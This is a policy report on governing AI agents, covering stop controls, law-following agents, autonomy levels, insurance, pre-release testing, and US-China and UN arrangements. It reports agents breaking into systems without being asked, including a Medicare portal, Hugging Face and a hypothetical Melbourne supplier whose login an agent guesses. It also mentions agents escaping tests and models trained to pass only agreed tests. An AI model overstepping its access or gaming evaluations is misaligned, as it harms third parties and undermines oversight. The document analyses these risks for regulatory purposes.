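### Stopping an agent

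Proposals would require that both the deployer and the provider have a control for switching off an agent. The deployer is most likely to notice that something is wrong, and the provider can act if the deployer doesn't notice or doesn't care. The provider of a hosted agent can switch it off for every customer within minutes, whereas a car recall depends on owners bringing their cars in. *Who Can Say No?* adds that a company needs a specific person who can tell when the system is wrong and stop a decision before it goes out, because a fast system can repeat a mistake a million times before anyone sees it.

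Developers had documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the Index. Four agents that could act by themselves had no documented way to pause or stop them. Some business platforms only allowed users to stop every agent at once, which a manager will hesitate to do if other agents are paying wages. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has cancelled the old supplier but not yet ordered from the new one. A rule should therefore require a way to stop each agent separately and a safe state for it to stop in.

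Withdrawing access is more drastic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that providers be able to cut off any user's access to the most capable systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic already can with their strongest cyber-security tools. People could use these systems only through hosted services or access agreements, so that every use could be traced to someone accountable.

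Security specialists objected strongly when the American government's June order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports on an open letter in which 126 signatories argued that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that defenders needed them to repair software before attackers struck. Their argument is convincing against cutting off a whole model over one weakness, but weaker against suspending one customer's agent after a break-in. Suspending a single agent requires knowing whose it is, so the power to stop agents depends partly on the duty to identify them.

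The provider's control doesn't work on a model that anyone can download, although each deployer can still stop its own copy.

### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

An accountant whose employer tells her to forge an invoice must refuse, and is liable if she doesn't. Agency law relies on this duty, because otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having somebody else commit them. Software has no such duty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that as agents become as competent as human experts at computer work, they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* summarises their remedy as designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for.

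The provider would carry most of this duty, since it trains the model. The proposal also covers unlawful methods that an agent chooses itself. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without being ordered to, and a law-following agent would have had to reject that method of finishing its research.

The case for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest when governments use them. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse or talk. An agent that obeys the official removes that obstacle. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any public power.

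Some laws are hard to apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* points to laws that require intent, which software may be unable to have, so an agent that followed only the letter of the law could go ahead with a break-in. The remedy is to ask whether the act would be illegal if a competent person did it knowingly. The paper also raises the harder problem of acts that are harmless when people do them but harmful when agents do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Obeying those rules would not prevent the harm, so legislatures would have to change them.

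An agent also can't settle questions on which lawyers disagree. A court may take three years to decide whether a discount breaks competition law, and a purchasing agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would buy very little. Sensible first rules would cover acts that are clearly illegal in most countries, such as entering a computer without permission, forging documents or bribing an official. Testers could measure how often an agent refuses to commit them, and the agent could ask a person about doubtful cases.

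The proposal also appeals to people who see little need for new legal concepts. Maarten Herbosch, who thinks tort law needs only repairs, co-wrote the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with 31 others. It calls law-following agents "plausibly desirable".

### Levels of autonomy

Applying every duty to every agent would be wasteful. The Index grades agents by how much they leave for the user to do, using a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The last column of the table shows one way to add duties as the user does less.

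| Level | The user's role | The bicycle maker's agent | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Compares prices when asked | Say that it is AI |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and ordering with the buyer | Keep a log |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks the buyer about preferences | Sign requests; enforce written limits |
| 4 | Approver | Orders by itself, and asks before risky steps | Approvals; a tested stop control; insurance |
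| 5 | Observer | Orders by itself while the buyer may watch | Outside testing before sale; possibly strict liability |

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, uses a similar scale to divide liability. The idea comes from two British laws on self-driving cars. Once an approved car is driving itself, the person inside is no longer criminally liable for how it drives, and responsibility moves to the company behind the system. After a crash, an insurer pays the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Interface would likewise leave most liability with an agent's user at levels 1 and 2, and move much of it to developers by level 5, where it thinks strict liability may be justified.

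The comparison with cars is imperfect, as Interface acknowledges. British cars need official authorisation to drive themselves and agents need none, so users have to take more care in choosing an agent. No such cars were on British roads when Interface wrote, so nobody knew whether the British system worked. Cars also switch fairly clearly between human and automatic driving, while an agent's autonomy can depend on how it is used. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent's autonomy at anything from level 2 to level 4, and HubSpot's agents at levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up and at level 5 once they run automatically. A single grade for a whole product would mean little, so regulators would have to grade each way of using it.

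The danger an agent poses depends on its task and its access as well as its autonomy. A level 5 agent that sorts holiday photographs needs less supervision than a level 3 agent with a company's bank password. Interface partly accounts for this by also considering which tools and outside systems the agent can reach.

A firm could even choose level 5 to escape liability. Interface argues that the bicycle maker should stay responsible for its choice of agent and for the access it granted, while the developer should answer for what the agent then did with that access. A developer could reduce its own liability by building in more points at which a person approves or intervenes, which would give it a commercial reason to add them.

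### Insurance

Compulsory insurance comes from motor law too. The deployer would buy it, as a driver does, and the victim would get paid without first having to prove which company made the mistake. This helps more with agents than with cars, because the victim may face a deployer, a provider and several toolmakers in different countries.

Insurers would have trouble setting a price. Suppose a break-in by a purchasing agent costs £500,000 on average. If one firm in 1,000 has a break-in each year, an insurer expects to pay £500 per policy, and if one in 100 does, £5,000. Nobody has the records to tell which rate is closer, and an insurer that guesses high will deter small firms from using agents. Incident reports would gradually provide the missing data. Until then, a legislature could require insurance only at levels 4 and 5 and cap the amount of cover.

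Interface also considers the objection that heavier liability would slow innovation and hurt small companies most. It finds little conclusive evidence either way, and suggests that liability may also lead to more work on safety.

### Tests and notice before release

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to contain them before anyone knows whether an experiment will succeed. A similar rule for AI would require the provider to isolate its tests from the internet, check that the isolation works, monitor the agents while they run, and have somebody ready to stop them. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may look for a way out. The rule would also have to cover models that no customer has used.

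Developers can fairly object that a sealed test may not show how an agent behaves on the real internet. But they can use copies of real websites for most tests. For the rest, they can limit the agent to systems whose owners have agreed to take part, and keep monitoring it even when they have to turn off the model's own safeguards.

Some of this is happening voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January. Because the decision was Anthropic's own, a competitor could choose not to delay.

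Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, published a proposal on 16 November for what should happen just before an AI model is released. As Biometric Update describes it, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threats everyone faces, even before anyone has committed an offence or had an incident to report. Developers would have to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. The assessment would cover the model together with its tools and safeguards, and developers would repeat it after an update or a safeguard failure. Outside evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep secret any findings that could help an attacker.

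Notice of this kind has precedents. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may choose to give the American government early access to certain models for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the order's approach to export controls on equipment with both civilian and military uses. Fusco would make notice mandatory but would not require a licence.

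Broad duties before release would burden small developers and delay honest security research. Fusco would limit the duties he proposes to cases where a model has a serious ability to carry out cyber-attacks and exposure to them is foreseeable. That would spare most companies, but someone has to judge whether a model meets these criteria, and the developer knows the most about it. His proposal also concerns release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened before release. To cover such cases, developers would have to notify a regulator before the first risky test, when they may not yet know how capable the model is.

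*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence on giving different users different access. It studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a few large American technology firms early use of a model that finds software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but this overstates the benefit because the number exploited did not change. The programme seems to have uncovered many more flaws without an increase in attacks. It also left firms in other countries less well protected, and regulators there might see the policy more as a trade advantage than a safeguard.

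### A break-in in Melbourne

The bicycle maker now tells its agent to find 5,000 gear sets for less than £40 each. A supplier in Melbourne quotes £46 and declines to share its wholesale prices. Without anyone in Leeds asking for it or knowing, the agent finds an old staff login page on the supplier's system, guesses the password and copies the price list, including the discounts that rival bicycle makers get. It then uses the list to negotiate a price of £38.

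| Rule | What it requires beforehand | What it triggers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The developer signs requests and the bicycle maker registers | The supplier traces the login to Leeds |
| Limits on authority | The bicycle maker lists the systems its agent may log in to | Investigators check whether the limit was missing or failed |
| Records and reports | Both companies keep logs | Whichever finds the break-in first tells the supplier and the authorities |
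| Power to stop | Both have a working control for this one agent | The bicycle maker stops it, and the developer suspends its access |
| Refusing unlawful acts | The developer trains and tests the agent to refuse break-ins | The developer has to find out why it didn't refuse |
| Liability and insurance | The bicycle maker buys cover | The insurer pays the supplier, then claims from whoever was at fault |
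| Tests and notice | The developer runs sealed tests, and notifies a regulator if the model is capable enough | The developer assesses the model again |

The list of permitted systems would have been the most dependable protection, because it works even if the agent's training fails. The software would have to block logins to any address that isn't on the list. Controlling only which stored passwords the agent could use would not have helped, since the agent guessed this one. Identification would have prevented the break-in only if the supplier's old page checked signatures, and a page with a guessable password probably doesn't. It helps later, when the supplier notices a strange login and can find out within a day whose it was.

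Who ultimately pays depends on which precaution failed. If the bicycle maker never wrote a list, it bears most of the fault. If it wrote one and the software didn't follow it, the developer should pay. If the bicycle maker followed the instructions and the agent still got around a sound limit, the developer would bear more of the cost at level 5 of Interface's scale than at level 3.

The supplier could lose as much as £40,000 (£8 on each of 5,000 gear sets) if the bicycle maker would otherwise have paid full price. The supplier may also lose customers who learn that a competitor has seen their discounts. Negligence law often doesn't cover financial losses like these, which involve no physical damage, so the insurance rule would have to include them explicitly. The bicycle maker should also have to give up the saving, even if it was blameless, for the same reason that an employer isn't allowed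 to keep the profits of a crime committed on its behalf.

Criminal law would probably do little. The law firm Buchalter's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) calls for the rule of law to take hold after the July break-ins, with computer-crime statutes as the model, but nobody in Leeds intended to enter the supplier's system.

British law can impose duties on the bicycle maker and American law on the developer, but Australia, where the harm occurred, has the least control over either. Its police can't search a server in California without American help, and a British register of agents is no use to the supplier unless people in Melbourne can query it. If the developer suspended an agent whenever a foreign company complained, a rival could shut down the bicycle maker's purchasing with a false report. If it waited for a court order, the agent might go on breaking into other suppliers'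 systems for weeks. Temporarily suspending the agent when a complainant produces a matching signature, with a quick appeal, would be a reasonable compromise, but all three countries would have to recognise the same signatures.

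## What rules between rival powers would cover, and what has been agreed

Britain, Australia and the United States are allies, so they could probably agree to recognise the same signatures on AI agents and to act on one another's complaints. The United States and China would find this harder, because each would ask what it could do if the other signed an agreement and then ignored it, and that depends largely on whether it would notice. Proposals for rules between states cover six main subjects, and breaches would be much easier to detect in some than in others.

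| Subject | Would other states see a breach? | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents that cross borders | Only if the victim finds the incident by itself | Compare the notices received with the break-ins that victims discover |
| Conduct when two states' autonomous systems meet | Usually for ships and aircraft, seldom for software | Radar, video and radio recordings |
| Human decision over the use of force | No | Records of who approved a strike, if the state will show them |
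| A state's responsibility for its companies' agents | Yes, if the state refuses to pay | A court or claims commission |
| Shared technical standards | Yes for signatures, often not for safety tests | Automatic checks, and repeating each other's tests |
| Limits on development | Partly, because large data centres are hard to hide | Satellite images, chip counts and inspections |

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

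American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s. Crews sometimes aimed guns at the other side, and captains steered across a rival ship's path to make it turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither government wanted one officer's misjudgement to start a war, so their navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the two countries signed in Moscow in May 1972.

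The agreement mainly tells captains and pilots how to behave:

- Ships must obey the international rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship that is watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each side must warn shipping, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger others.
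- The two navies must exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or cover encounters between submerged submarines. Breaches were easy to see, because a captain could photograph a gun aimed at his ship, and naval officers could discuss the photograph at the next annual meeting. Each navy also had crews at risk and could expect the same treatment in return. The agreement could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

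In a 2023 article on accidents involving autonomous weapons, Kahn proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. States would agree on basic guidelines for such accidents and on ways to share information so that nobody mistook an accident for an attack. She thought it was a good time to start because armed forces had begun to use the technology but its future form was still undecided. She also saw a precedent in civil aviation, where a UN agency was drafting model rules for uncrewed aircraft at the request of its member states.

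The agreement would have to settle what protection uncrewed craft have when rival militaries meet. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider, a small uncrewed vehicle for ocean research, while its operators were trying to recover it off the Philippines. The operators asked for it back by radio. China returned it five days later, after explaining that its sailors had wanted to identify an unknown object. The two countries already had rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft, but it was unclear how far these protected a craft with nobody on board.

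Most of the 1972 rules would work for uncrewed ships and aircraft. A drone boat could show a particular light when it is steering itself, and its owner could publish a radio frequency for reaching the operator. States would also need a rule for what a commander may do when an uncrewed craft doesn't answer a warning. A crewed ship that doesn't answer may be hostile, but a drone may have lost its radio link.

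### Where software differs from ships

A warship can be identified by its flag and hull number. An agent inside a foreign computer network has no such markings unless its provider digitally signs its requests, and an intelligence service that sends an agent to steal secrets won't sign anything. Such an agent is more like a submerged submarine, whose location no navy wants to announce. No government would accept an agreement that made it disclose its spying, so the victim of a break-in would still have to work out whether it was an accident or espionage.

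Software also leaves people less time to react. Two captains on a collision course usually have a few minutes to signal to each other, but an agent can try thousands of passwords before anyone reads the first alert.

A third difference is that agents are harder to control than naval captains. A captain can obey an order to stop aiming guns at foreign ships, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers that nobody had asked them to enter. A government's promise about how agents will behave is therefore only as reliable as the provider's control over them. Navies also belong to states, while most agents belong to companies and their customers, so an annual meeting on agents would need company engineers as well as officials. Those engineers would have commercial secrets to protect.

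Kahn's analogy therefore fits the military drones she had in mind well, but fits office agents less well. For software, the most useful parts of the 1972 agreement are probably the regular meeting of specialists and the choice to regulate conduct rather than limit what either side could build.

### Notice of incidents that cross borders

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that rival powers could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American electricity company. American officials would see an intrusion from China into their power grid, and might have only hours to decide whether it was the start of an attack. A message from Beijing that named the Chinese company and explained how to recognise the agent's traffic could stop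 them from retaliating.

A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, though. To be convincing, the message would have to include information that a deliberate attacker would not want to give away, such as the agent's records, the addresses it was using and a way to cut it off.

The United States and China have made more progress on this subject than on most of the others. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. The mismatch may have been smaller, since the official American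 account, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), also lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants. Even so, a channel for incidents needs people at both ends who can read an agent's records.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. Their accounts match closely but give the dialogue different names. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Americans said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the phrase the Americans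 use, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference could matter because an official might read "SI incident" as covering only the most advanced systems and decide that a break-in by an ordinary office AI agent did not need reporting.

Neither account defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would probably not cover a case like the Medicare breach, which did little damage. Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November, but *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report on the two presidents' meeting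 that month, does not mention the exchange.

A country could often hide an incident successfully, because the victim may never notice a break-in unless somebody reports it, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Suppose victims discover 30% of break-ins by themselves and can trace half of those to a country, so that 15% of hidden incidents come to light. A country that hides one incident then has an 85% chance of getting away with it, but if it hides ten, the chance that at least one comes to light is 1 - 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%. The channel could therefore expose a government that regularly hid incidents, but probably not one that hid a single serious incident.

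Crisis communication also requires someone to answer the call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September 2026 announcements include a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests both sides know about the problem.

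A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, considers a sweeping agreement with the United States unrealistic. She recommends narrower steps, including joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In such an exercise, one side could report an invented break-in and time the other's reply. This would be an easy way to test the channel between them, and neither side would have to reveal a real failure.

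### Human decision over the use of force

States have negotiated longest over autonomous weapons. Government experts agreed on a definition in 2026 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the definition is one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. It covers both a single drone and a swarm but does not restrict the use of either. It may leave out a weapon that waits for a person to press a button, even if that person knows almost nothing about the target.

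About 100 countries wanted to follow the definition with a binding treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The members agreed only to keep working until 2028 on possible rules, which may not be binding. InfoCom reports that the negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning, and that some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

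Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest that willing states negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did this after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. They got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from it because they feared an attack by Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason if the main military powers did not join.

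Even voluntary principles have lost support. Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest text at summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed 20 non-binding principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The principles call for human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the summit, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed uncertainty about relations between Europe and the United States.

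Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, whereas under the second a general could approve a whole campaign and let machines choose the targets.

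The Chinese account contains neither rule. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and mentions no military use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Both accounts could still be accurate, since the presidents may have discussed weapons and China may have chosen not to publicise it. But Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to a promise that Beijing has never published.

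According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side had good reason to keep this narrower promise, since neither leader would want a computer to start a nuclear war, but keeping a person involved in ordinary strikes is a military disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations.

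Other states could not see whether a country was keeping a rule that a person must approve each strike, because a missile lands the same way whether a person approved it or a computer launched it. Even a record of the approval may show little about how carefully the person considered the target. If one officer approved 600 targets in an eight-hour shift, each would get an average of 48 seconds, and the government could still truthfully claim that a human had decided on every strike.

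A state that wanted others to believe its records could publish a digital fingerprint of them each day, which is a short code calculated from the records that reveals nothing about their contents. If investigators later examined a disputed strike, the state could show them the records, and they could recalculate the code to check that the records had not changed since the code was published. They could not check whether the original records were true. The method might settle an argument about one strike, but a state that fears for its survival probably won't rely on it.

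### A state's responsibility for its companies' agents

If an American company's agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, that government may want the United States to answer for it. The UN's International Law Commission set out international law's general rules for this in 2001. A state is responsible for its own officials and armed forces, for private people who act on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. OpenAI was running its own test when its agent entered the Medicare portal, so these rules would not make the United States responsible.

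States must also take reasonable care that people on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a private company's smelter in Canada damaged farms in the American state of Washington, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

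A government's knowledge of the risk matters in both cases. In June 2026 the US government could have said it had no reason to expect an agent to break into an Australian portal, but it can hardly say that now. If it does nothing and another American agent breaks into a foreign hospital, the harmed country will have a stronger claim than Australia had. However, governments still disagree about how far this duty of care applies to computer networks.

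Space law offers a stricter model. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault or a private company owned the object. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

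A similar rule for agents would make the provider's home country pay the victim's government, then recover the money from the provider. It would help a small firm that can't afford to sue an American developer in California. It would also give the home country a financial reason to supervise its developers. A refusal to pay would be public, and a court or claims commission could decide disputed cases.

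The main difficulty is proving where the agent came from. Everyone knew whose satellite had fallen on Canada. Space launches are also few, and states register what they send up, while agents may carry out millions of tasks a day for customers worldwide. It also isn't obvious why the United States should pay if a customer in Brazil tells an American agent to rob a bank in Kenya. States could start with cases in which providers are testing their own agents, as in the known break-ins of 2026, because no customer is involved.

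### Shared technical standards

Agents' signatures would be fairly easy to verify, because a computer can check them automatically. Websites already prove their identity with a similar system. Certain organisations issue certificates to websites, and browsers carry a list of the organisations whose certificates they accept. In 2011 a hacker broke into one of these organisations, DigiNotar of the Netherlands, and created false certificates that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Within days of the discovery, the companies that make browsers removed DigiNotar from their lists without needing a treaty, and it soon went bankrupt.

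Rival states such as China and the United States could each keep a list of trusted AI agent providers and accept signatures from providers on the other's list until that list proved unreliable. A provider removed from a list would lose customers because many websites would turn its agents away. The danger is that a government could remove a rival's providers for commercial reasons while citing security.

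Standards for safety tests are harder to verify. If both countries agreed to measure how often an agent tries to leave a sealed test, each could report a good score for its own models, and the other would have to repeat the test to be sure. American researchers can already do this with Chinese models that anyone can download. Chinese researchers can't do it as thoroughly with American models that run only on their developers' computers, so China would give up less secrecy than the United States. A developer could also train a model to do well only on the agreed test.

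A standard vocabulary would also make the September channel more useful. The two countries could agree on what counts as an incident without revealing anything about their models.

### Limits on development

A limit on development would be the most ambitious rule and the hardest to check. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

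Inspectors could see some of the activity that an agreement would restrict. Suppose it banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in California's law. A chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, used at 40% of that capacity, would do 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days. A developer would therefore need about 32,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. If each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the data centre would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of such a site.

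A developer could cheat by spreading the same work over a year. It would then need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial data centre. It could also divide the work among several sites, or find a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing.

Satellites can't show what the chips are calculating, either. An inspector inside the building could count the chips and read the electricity meter, but would need the developer's records to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers. The same problem would affect any limit on how much AI research AI systems do themselves, because that work runs on the same chips.

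AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors did. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Checks like these would not catch a trained model, because it can be sent out of a data centre over a cable.

Engineers might build chips that keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs, but a rival power would have to trust whoever made them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had proposed chips that report their own location. Joint design and inspection might reduce this distrust, but would take years.

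American export controls could also make counting harder. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne. He thinks China is probably many years behind. As it catches up, American sales records will cover less and less of its computing power. The controls may slow a rival that has not yet agreed to any rules, but they would make a later agreement harder to verify.

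### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It assesses the evidence but sets no rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy. The General Assembly is due to meet on 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

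The panel could help rivals agree on facts, such as how often agents exceed their instructions, before they argue about rules. But it depends on what companies and governments choose to share, so it can't act as an inspector. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and asked member states to establish a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

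That same month, a divided committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian-proposed resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's count of 47 abstentions, while Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, gives 42. The full Assembly is to consider the text in December.

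The text calls for a central UN role in discussions of AI and for respect for human rights, but it excludes military uses. Russia has said it sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to the Russian site 72news. A Russian diplomat accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions. The Geneva weapons talks had ended only days earlier, with Russia among the states opposing binding rules. Some governments may have voted against the draft because of its sponsors, who included North Korea and Belarus, so the 57 votes against it don't necessarily show opposition to the panel itself.

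The American position is clearer. The United States will discuss incidents with China directly, but at present it won't give an international body authority over its developers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

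### Three designs for institutions

A 2023 survey counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions (cited in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Many are modeled on an existing body, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Mustafa Suleyman and Ian Bremmer proposed three arrangements for governing AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). A scientific panel would give governments an agreed account of what AI can do. The United States and China would manage their rivalry through something like arms control, and try to stop dangerous systems from spreading. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to AI crises. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, in which finance officials and central banks watch for threats to the financial system. Companies would take part as well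 as states, because Suleyman and Bremmer think governments can't control AI without them.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue that no single institution could handle everything that AI affects. They expect, and recommend, a set of overlapping institutions, each working on part of the problem, such as scientific assessment, standards, security or access to the technology. A deadlock in one would not stop the others. The present arrangement already looks rather like this, with a UN panel, a weapons convention, military summits and talks between Washington and Beijing.

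Kerry and colleagues at Brookings, who contrasted AI with nuclear energy, prefer a network in which governments, standards organisations, researchers and national AI institutes divide the work and share results, with no central body in charge. This suits a technology that changes every few months, because two institutes can revise a shared test much faster than 190 governments can revise a treaty.

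These designs offer different things to a country such as Kenya, which has no leading AI developer but uses foreign AI in its banks and hospitals. Suleyman and Bremmer's scientific panel would give Kenya information it couldn't afford to collect itself. Kenya would have little influence over the rest of their plan, since the United States and China would negotiate the most important limits between themselves. A stability board might also leave Kenya out, because South Africa is the only African member of the Financial Stability Board.

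Overlapping institutions give Kenya more places to raise its concerns, and its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as China's. But Kenya needs officials who can follow all of these institutions. Natorski finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important initiatives. Powerful states can also take each question to whichever institution suits them, or to none.

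Kenya was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, alongside the United States, Britain, Japan and others. A small country gains influence in such a network by doing useful technical work, and Kenya could learn there how to test the AI agents its banks buy. China was not a founding member, so the network does little about the rivalry between the two leading powers. The network also can't make a developer stop.

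Countries without leading developers would gain most from prompt notice of incidents, payment for harm and signatures that their own websites can check. A treaty on notice and payment would need the consent of the countries where the developers are based. But a country with a large market can, on its own, demand notice from any company that sells there, as Australia plans to do. Kenya might have to act with its neighbours, so that developers would rather report their failures than lose the combined market.
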